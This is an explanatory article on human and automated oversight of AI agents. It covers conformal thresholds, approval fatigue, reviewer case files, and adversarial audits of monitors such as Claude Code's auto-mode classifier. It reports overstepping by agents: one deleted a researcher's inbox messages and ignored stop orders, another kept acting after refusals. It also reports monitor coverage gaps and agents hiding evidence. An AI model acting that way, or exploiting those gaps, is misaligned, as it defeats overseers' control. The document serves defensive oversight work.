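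Calibrating an agent's confidence at each step doesn't calibrate it for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that agents retry failed calls and revise their plans, so a task can succeed even if a step fails. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises the usual practice of judging confidence from the final action only, and uses the whole run instead. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state, at every step, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. The reward is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the agent the best average score when it reports its true estimate. According to the paper, this training can make even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal.

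These methods predict task success, not safety. The shop's agent could have correctly predicted that it would finish the job and still have deleted every row of `customers_test`. The shop needs scores that it has checked against harmful outcomes.

### Conformal risk control

The shop can also choose a threshold without trusting the probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works with any score. The shop sets a limit on harm, tries each threshold on past cases, and keeps the most permissive one that stays within the limit after a small correction.

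Suppose the shop has 1,999 past runs, about two days' work, and 8 of them caused harm. It wants no more than 0.2% of future runs to cause harm. For each threshold, it replays the records and counts the harmful runs that the monitor would not have stopped in time. The corrected rate is (that count + 1) ÷ (1,999 + 1). The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next run is harmful. The counts below are invented.

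| Stop when a score is above | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Corrected rate | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.35% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.20% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10% | 480 |

The shop chooses 0.7. The guarantee would still hold with a poor monitor, but the shop would have to stop many more runs to stay within the same budget.

The corrected rate cannot be lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of past runs. With 1,999 runs, the minimum is 0.05%. Meeting a budget of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 labelled runs, with no harm missed in any of them.

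**The guarantee covers the next run only on average**, across all the sets of past runs that the shop might have drawn, so a particular week can exceed the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that marks growths in images of the gut, with a budget of 10% for missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were over 10%.

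The guarantee also has two conditions. One is that a stricter threshold must never increase the loss. This usually holds, but it fails if stopping a run does damage, for instance by leaving a database change half finished. When the condition fails, the loss can exceed the budget by any amount up to the maximum.

The other condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the past cases and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. Runs of similar tasks by the same agent may come close to this, but the actions within a run don't, because an agent that picks the wrong table in step 1 will export and delete the wrong rows later. If the shop treated 50 runs of 40 actions each as 2,000 independent cases, it would greatly overstate its evidence.

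Opoku and Banahene (*ToolChain-CRC*, 2026) and Yu and colleagues solve this by treating each whole run as one case. The steps within a run can then depend on one another in any way, and only the runs have to be exchangeable. However, this leaves the shop with 1,000 cases a day to learn from instead of 40,000.

Yu and colleagues add that replaying old records gives the right answer only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run, because a warning or a refusal that lets the agent retry would change what the agent does next. The shop's boundary includes such refusals, so the shop would have to collect its runs with them in place, preferably on a copy of the database where harmful actions can finish safely.

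### Tests on agents

In tests, calibrating on whole runs kept harm within budget, but often by stopping a large share of runs. When Yu and colleagues set a harm budget of 5% of runs, harm fell to an average of 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. The gate stopped about half of Qwen2.5's runs, and the share of tasks the agent finished by itself fell from 44% to about 17%. With Qwen3, the gate stopped 99% of runs.

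The scorer was a simple weighted checklist, so a better one would probably stop fewer actions. Giving the scorer only the records connected to the proposed action helped at some budgets, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. So the benefit on these tasks may have come from shortening the history rather than from selecting relevant records.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied the method to single actions by agents that operate a phone. They divided their data into blocks to reduce the effect of dependence between steps. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4% and a needless intervention rate of 19%. On 150 harmless tasks, the needless intervention rate was 0.4%. An unguarded agent, AutoGLM, had a lower harm rate of 3.6% but handled only 44% of the harmful tasks correctly, compared with 80% for CORA. A conformal budget sets a ceiling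 on harm, and the method allows as much action as fits under that ceiling, so it does not necessarily minimise harm.

An overall budget can also hide a concentration of harm in a rare kind of action. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined the separate fields of tool calls, such as an email's recipient and its text, with six models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a violation when hostile text had changed a field and the method still allowed the field. On one set of tests, a method with an overall budget of 10% allowed every attacked field that determines where an action goes, such as the recipient. Its violation rate across all fields was still only 2.9%, because harmless fields diluted the average.

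The shop has the same problem. Its ten permanent deletions a day make up 0.025% of its actions, so all ten could be wrong while the overall rate of harm stayed below 0.03%.

Rahman and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold and budget for each kind of field. With a 1% budget for the fields that direct an action, violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% across the six models. When they compared defences, rejecting every flagged call reduced task success from 35% to 10%, while replacing suspicious values with trusted ones reduced it to 25%. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the data for any one calibration, far too few to support a 1% budget, so the researchers had to pool them with other high-risk fields. For events that rare, the shop is better off with a fixed rule.

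### When to re-estimate

A threshold set on past data becomes less reliable as conditions change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds how much a conformal guarantee can weaken, using a measure of distance between the old and new data. Rahman and colleagues give a simple version, in which expected harm is at most the budget plus that distance. With a budget of 0.2% and a distance of 5 percentage points, the bound is 5.2%. Even a modest change therefore makes the guarantee nearly useless for keeping harm rare.

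Their tests suggest that regular recalibration keeps violations under the 2% budget. As they gradually made the detector noisier, violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7% under a single fixed threshold but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% with recalibration. When the form of the attacks changed, a fixed threshold let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought this below 0.1%, but the detector had become so uninformative that the system interfered with 84% of harmless fields, and the shop would need a new monitor.

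Opoku and Banahene tested drift in simulated runs with a target of 8%. After conditions worsened, a method that checked only the final answer let through 10.4%, and a fixed threshold on the whole run let through 1.3%. Their full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, let through 0.6% but intervened in 68% of runs. In a later test, the full method's measured risk was only 0.3%, but its formal allowance for drift had a median of about 67 percentage points, which made its guarantee too loose to rely on.

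The shop should re-estimate after these changes:

| Change | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt, tool or type of task | The monitor's calibration and threshold, from new runs |
| New version of the monitor | The same, by rescoring recent runs |
| New way to undo an action, or more valuable data | L |
| New reviewers, or a much heavier workload | c and r |

Some changes come without notice, for instance when a provider updates a model. The daily number of alarms is an easy warning sign to track because nobody has to label anything. If the shop normally gets 163 alarms a day and the alarms are independent, nearly every day should bring between 125 and 200. A count outside that range needs an explanation, whether it is too high or too low.

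Counting confirmed harm is more direct. Opoku and Banahene describe an alarm that the shop can check as often as it likes without raising its overall chance of a false alarm. In a simplified version for the shop, the acceptable rate is 4 harmful runs in 1,000. A counter starts at 1, triples after each harmful run and shrinks by 0.8% after each harmless one. At the acceptable rate, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The counter reaches 20 on about the fourth day if harm doubles to 8 runs a day, and within the first day if harm triples. When it reaches 20, the shop should lower the threshold while it collects new runs, and restart the counter after recalibrating.

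## Giving the reviewer a case they can judge

If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, most of the approval steps in its boundary would stop very little. But a reviewer's catch rate depends on how many requests they have already answered and what each request shows, and the shop controls both.

### The test with 1,053 reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode's classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

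| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still misses 11% of the commands. These testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

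The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop examining them.

Anthropic sees signs of it in ordinary use too. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Of these users, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

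### Weaknesses of the comparison

The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. An engineer responsible for the shop's customer records would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody knows how much more. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode its default, so it had an interest in the result. It published the counts, which helps, but its article doesn't explain how it chose the commands or decided when to show them.

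Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may not be due to fatigue. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. At the shop, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged, so a mode can have a lower percentage without having fewer harmful sessions. For example,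 63 harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 1,000 flagged manual sessions but 2.4% of 2,625 flagged auto mode sessions.

Independent research supports the idea that reviewers become fatigued. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

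But people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action, described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of those seven. The plain language may have helped, but the session was also short, and bad requests were common enough to keep people alert.

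Another group in the same study set standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The shop's boundary also returns "ask" for many events, which protects nothing unless the reviewer judges them well.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. A likely reason is that a plan describes the user's own goal in words they understand and arrives once, before any work starts, whereas a permission prompt may show a line of code in the middle of another task.

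The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, though. Many users probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, and the figures don't show how many harmful plans they approve. An engineer could easily approve the shop's plan despite its missing check, because it looks sensible and doesn't name a table.

The shop should therefore consult people on the plan, to settle what "stale" and "test" mean. It should also get separate approval just before the permanent deletion, because the table and the number of rows aren't known until then.

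Checks between those points can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that made mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster with checkpoints during the task than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that every step so far is right falls to 59% after five steps and 35% after ten (0.9¹⁰). An early check leaves fewer steps to search for the first mistake and fewer to repeat.

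Their method estimates the time that each possible stretch between checkpoints would cost. Leaving out the time to explain the correction, which is needed wherever the checkpoints fall, the cost of one stretch is roughly:

time to confirm + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to search as far as m + time to redo from m)

An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints that takes the least of the user's time. It does not minimise harm, and it assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise that it is wrong. Permanent deletions at the shop still need approval, even where the algorithm would skip a checkpoint.

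Good placement also matters because reviewers often can't correct a run that has gone wrong. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people. The strategy had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

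In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseers have too much to follow and tend to accept a suggestion once they have seen it. Over months, overseers also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to recognise a mistake.

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As an automated system becomes more capable, its operator's skills and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system fails. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises her as saying that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst.

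Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could also make the agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's data cover single sessions, and Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots and developers' own reports. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at resolving hidden defects in an agent's code. The study covered 36 participants at a single point in time, so it can't rule out a slow decline.

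Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. At the shop, they could look like this:

| Remedy | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The table's owner writes down what should go before seeing the agent's command |
| Better choice of decisions | The owner reviews related reversible changes as one batch |
| Monitoring of reviewers | A manager checks whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same |
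| Training | Engineers regularly maintain a database without the agent |
| Breaks and rotation | Nobody answers 50 requests in one sitting |
| Suitable roles | The person who wants the job finished doesn't approve the deletion |

Rotation is easy to arrange. If four people share the shop's 163 daily alarms, each gets about 41. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many cases to a reviewer who is getting tired can reduce safety, so the system must limit how many it escalates.

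The paper doesn't test these remedies together, and some have drawbacks. Users may dislike the friction, and timing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers turned review time into a target, reviewers could leave the window open longer.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent asks for permission to act, while a search engine returns a page to evaluate. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

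### What helps people find an agent's mistakes

Recent experiments support that warning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants had the usual long list of steps and summaries, and they missed small but important mistakes. One read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

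The second study compared three ways of summarising a run. People found the fewest errors when given a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most when given a list of the task's requirements showing how the agent had handled each. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built an interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These effect sizes are rough because the study had so few participants, but a tidy display isn't enough to make reviewers accurate.

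Participants' confidence was misleading in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment too. They each completed six small programming tasks with an agent, and in some, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants resolved only 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't prove that a compulsory delay would help, since finding and fixing a defect itself takes time.

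A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A warning therefore belongs in the request it concerns, because a general reminder at the start of the day would probably wear off.

Software can help gather the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that groups an agent's actions and links each group to its sources. In most of the tests, the program helped eight language models identify decisions that a user should verify and find the evidence for them. Because the tests scored only models, they don't show that people judge better with the program's output.

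### A case file for the near-deletion

A case file gathers what a reviewer needs for one decision. The table shows the shop's held command as a bare prompt and as a case file.

| | Bare prompt | Case file |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for | – | "Clear out stale test customers", with no definition of "stale" or "test" |
| What the agent proposes | `DELETE FROM customers_test` | The same command, which would delete all 1,840 rows |
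| What nobody can undo | – | The deletion is permanent. A file holds a copy of all 1,840 rows, but not changes made after the export, and nobody has tested restoring from it |
| Evidence | – | The live shop read this table 19 seconds before the rule held the command (database log). No step checked who uses the table (run record) |
| The agent's reason | – | "The name includes 'test', so every row must be test data." Unverified |
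| Still unknown | – | How many rows belong to real customers |
| What would justify approval | – | Proof that staff created every row and that the live shop needs none of them |
| Choices | Allow or deny | 1. Refuse, and have the agent list the accounts that staff created. 2. Refuse, and forbid any deletion from this table. 3. Hide accounts that the owner has checked, with 48 hours to restore them. 4. Approve this command once |
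| Who decides, and by when | Whoever is at the keyboard | The table's owner, within 24 hours. No answer means refusal |

Someone who saw only the prompt would have to guess from the table's name, as the agent did. With the case file, the owner can see that the live shop is using the table and choose the first option.

The evidence comes from the database and the run record because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, an agent's list of actions said it had selected 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. The agent's own reason is labelled and placed after the evidence so that it is less likely to shape the owner's first impression. Each item of evidence should link to its log entry.

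*Cybernetic and Epistemic* suggests that an agent's hand-back should include the condition that would reverse its conclusion. The row on what would justify approval follows this suggestion, so that the owner has a specific condition to check.

The first two choices differ because an agent may look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The reviewer should be able to say either "Don't run this command" or "Don't delete anything from this table."

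A program can fill in most of the file from the record. The choices need more thought, and a model could draft them for the owner to edit.

Nobody has tested this exact format. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that vary the timing and content of checkpoints and measure how well people understand the checkpoints and how many errors they find. The shop should treat its case file as a first draft and measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it than without it.

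### Who decides, and how long they have

The reviewer has to understand the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, but the pattern supports sending deletions to the table's owner, who knows what the rows are for, rather than to whichever engineer is free.

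The engineer who gave the instruction can explain what "stale" means but shouldn't approve the deletion, because they want the job finished. If that engineer also owns the table, a second person should decide. Every owner also needs a deputy, or requests will expire when the owner is on holiday.

**The request should have a time limit, but the reviewer should not be given a target for how fast to answer.** One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described almost abandoning review when a delivery was due in three hours. A manager who counts cases closed per hour creates the same pressure every day.

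The screen should make the safe choice the easy one. Pressing Enter shouldn't approve anything, and a permanent deletion should never have a "don't ask again" button. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task allows. At the shop, a dry run would count and list the rows a command matches without deleting them.

### Stopping a run midway

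A reviewer may also need to stop a running agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. A stop button should therefore work outside the model, by halting the harness and suspending the agent's database account.

People do use the option to stop an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. This was often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, so the shop should show the current action and the stop button together.

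After a stop, the reviewer needs to know what has already changed. Suppose an agent is deleting 1,840 rows in batches of 200 and someone stops it after the third batch. The database has lost 600 rows, and the screen should list them and offer to restore them. If the agent had deleted all the rows in a single transaction, which a database either completes or cancels, stopping it before the end would have left every row in place.

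### Recording the reviewer's reasons

The record should hold the case file as the reviewer saw it, the decision, how long it took and a short reason. The reason should be more specific than "Looks fine", which is too vague to help anyone. For example, an engineer who reads "Refused because the live shop reads this table" knows what to fix, and that reason could become a rule that checks for recent use before any deletion.

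Reviewers should record on the form what they checked, not how confident they feel. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they resolved the defect than on tasks where they didn't, but their confidence hardly differed between the two.

**A long run of approvals isn't a reason to stop asking for approval.** Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a settled preference. A team that wants to relax a rule should look at why reviewers approved each action and what happened afterward.

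Reviewers should also learn how their decisions turned out. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the increase, because there was no comparison group that didn't get the results.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

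Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The main duties for these systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act requires oversight to be effective. People must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

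The list is also useful for testing approval screens that the Act doesn't cover, such as the shop's. The shop's bare prompt lets a person intervene, but it gives them almost nothing to interpret and no way to reverse a deletion. Mitchell and colleagues criticise rules of this kind for specifying what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can at each decision. An organisation that uses an agent to screen job applicants would therefore be wise to measure how many bad decisions its reviewers catch, and how that changes over a working day.

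## Testing the arrangement with periodic adversarial audits

To measure how many bad decisions its reviewers catch, the shop needs cases it already knows are bad. Real bad decisions are too rare, and nobody can count those that every check missed, so an adversarial audit uses planted cases.

There is no settled way to run periodic adversarial audits. According to the US standards agency NIST (2026), best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are nascent. But the outside audits of 2026 provide a workable procedure, and simple statistics show how much confidence a result deserves.

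### The procedure

1. **Set the scope.** The auditors list the agents, tools and checks they will test, and decide what counts as a pass before they see any results.
2. **Seed known problems.** They mix harmful cases with harmless ones, because a monitor that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
3. **Score each case.** They note which check caught it, how long that took, and how many harmless cases the same check stopped.
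4. **Repair.** The engineers receive half of the cases, with explanations, and fix what failed. The auditors keep the other half sealed.
5. **Re-test on the sealed half.** The auditors run both the old and the new version on it, so that a difference in the score can't come from one set being easier.

An audit with a narrow scope can make oversight look better than it is. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The pair could read OpenAI's code, documents and monitor prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate what share of the agents' work was monitored at all. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that monitoring could cover 99.2% of Codex traffic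 but only about 75–94% of another kind of internal agent traffic, with substantial uncertainty. An audit limited to Codex would have missed the larger gap. The pair also found several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored.

The sealed half guards against repairs that fix only the examples. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote monitors for other programs, some after seeing examples of failures. The examples cut the miss rate from 18% to 4% on the kinds of failure they covered, but only from 28% to 19% on other kinds. A team that re-tests on the cases it repaired will measure something like the larger improvement, but should expect the smaller one in use.

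### Testing the record, the monitors and the reviewers separately

If a deletion that auditors planted as a test goes through, it may be missing from the log, the monitor may have failed to flag it, or the table's owner may have approved it. These faults need different repairs, so the log, the monitor and the owner's review need separate tests.

| Target | Seeded test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
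| Record | A scripted run with a known list of events | Every event appears once, whole and under the right run |
| Monitors and boundary | A harmful action in a copy of a recorded run; a forbidden command on a copy of the database | The monitor flags the action; the command changes nothing |
| Reviewers | A harmful request among ordinary ones | The reviewer refuses it and gives a sound reason |

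The scripted run should include cases where log entries tend to go missing, such as a long command, a handover to a subagent and a job on a laptop. An event logged without its full arguments counts as a failure. The auditors should also change one entry in a copy of the log and confirm that the fingerprint check flags the change. METR argues that observability tools should count as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The audit should therefore also check who can switch logging off.

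Each escalation limit needs a test on both sides. The shop lets its agents change up to 2,000 rows without approval, so the auditors try a change of 2,000 rows, which should go through, and one of 2,001, which should wait for approval.

A monitor's flag is useful only if it reaches a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review, although later filters can discard flagged attacks before then. It recommends that companies publish the share of work they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

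### Keeping the tests harmless

Auditors can test a monitor by adding a harmful action to a copy of an old run. The monitor only reads text, so nothing will carry out the action. Testing the boundary requires a working gate, so the shop should run that test on a copy of the database filled with invented customers, using passwords that the live system rejects.

The copy should have no internet connection unless the test needs one. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests took actions against real outsiders. According to Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, the institute's remedies include justifying network access for each test and using monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

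Auditors can test reviewers by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. At the shop, approving a planted test request should not run any command, and the screen should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides.

Staff should know that tests happen throughout the year, but not when. Managers should see results only for the whole group and keep them out of appraisals. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, including useful work. One person on duty needs the full list of seeded cases so nobody spends a night investigating an invented incident. Everyone else has to treat any alarm as real. After each test, the auditors mark the seeded cases in the record so nobody counts them as real harm or uses them to set a threshold.

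Some failures can't be planted. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes injecting several kinds of fault into live runs, but the researchers had to use genuine cases of fabrication, in which an agent makes something up. They also tested their monitors on someone else's collection of runs, which included 771 failures. With false alarms limited to 5%, their main monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, no better than flagging runs at random. The shop should therefore add real incidents to its planted failures, starting with the near-deletion of `customers_test`.

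### Apollo's two weeks with auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used this procedure on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. In a two-week pilot, the company inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding runs. The attacks came from three datasets covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic revised the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

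The held-out rate on its own may be slightly higher. If the old classifier missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss 12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02, or about 7.8%. Anthropic doesn't give separate rates or the number of attacks, so outsiders can't tell how precise the figures are. Still, the improvement on unseen cases is good evidence that the repairs did more than block the examples. The lost 2% is a reason to re-run the cases a monitor already catches, because a repair can break something that worked.

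**The 7% miss rate describes Apollo's test cases, not ordinary traffic.** Apollo built those cases to find where the classifier fails, and Anthropic calls them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate on ordinary traffic could still be higher, because honest overreach can be harder to recognise than theft. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of artificial data leaks and 17% of real overeager actions, so its overall miss rate depends on the mix. It would be about 16% if nine in ten harmful actions were overeager and the rest were leaks, and about 7% if the proportions were reversed. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had.

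Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A score can't settle this question. Stepping in early blocks more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a monitor catches every one of n seeded problems. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

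(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 30 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 cases without a miss.

For an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing hostile instructions meant to steer an agent, and ran each one ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But if the ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent cases, and the bound is about 4%.

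The same result also provides little evidence about the classifier. With auto mode off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models resisted nearly all of them without help. To test a check, auditors have to give it harmful actions directly, as Apollo did.

When a monitor misses some cases, Wilson's interval gives the range of plausible miss rates. With p now the measured rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

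(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This is why the range for Anthropic's 52 overeager cases is as wide as 9% to 30%. Narrowing it to about five points either side of 17% would require roughly 220 cases.

Comparing two versions of a monitor takes many more. The usual formula for the number of cases needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

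The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For miss rates of 12% and 7%, the formula gives about 540 independent cases for each version. Confirming a larger improvement takes far fewer cases, about 80 for each version if the miss rate drops from 40% to 20%.

Running both versions on the same cases saves work because only the cases whose result changes carry information about the difference. If 6.8% of all cases are caught only by the new version and 1.8% only by the old one, the miss rate still falls by five points, but a single set of about 270 cases is enough to detect the change.

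Ten variations on one idea don't count as ten cases in any of these formulas. The auditors should count distinct ideas, and write new ones before adding more variations.

### How often to audit

Suppose a fault appears on a random day and hides one kind of action from the monitor. If only a quarterly audit can find it, the fault will last about 45 days on average. If that kind of action accounts for one of the shop's four harmful actions a day, about 45 harmful actions will go unchecked. A small seeded test every day would find the fault within about a day, if the test covers that kind of action.

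*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of things that change quickly. Its recommendations are for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, but the reasoning also holds for a shop whose model provider may update a model at any time.

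Some changes should force an early audit of the parts they affect, before the change goes live if possible:

- **A new model** needs its own test of the monitors, on runs by that model.
- **A new tool** may act without leaving a full entry in the record, or may fall outside the boundary's rules. It needs a test of both.
- **Wider permissions** make new kinds of harm possible. The auditors should write seeds for them and check that reviewers understand the new requests.
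- **A new version of a monitor** needs a re-test even if nothing else has changed. Apollo expects to run its campaigns when one ships or when the risk from models rises.

An incident should also prompt a review. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At the shop, a growing list of exceptions to the boundary's rules is a less obvious warning sign, because each exception lets an agent do more but none looks like a major change on its own.

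Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad result. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that AI companies' public records name a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit finishes, but no role that would withdraw it. The shop should name one person who can suspend an agent after a failed audit, and that person shouldn't depend on the agent's output.

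### Who should audit, and what independence requires

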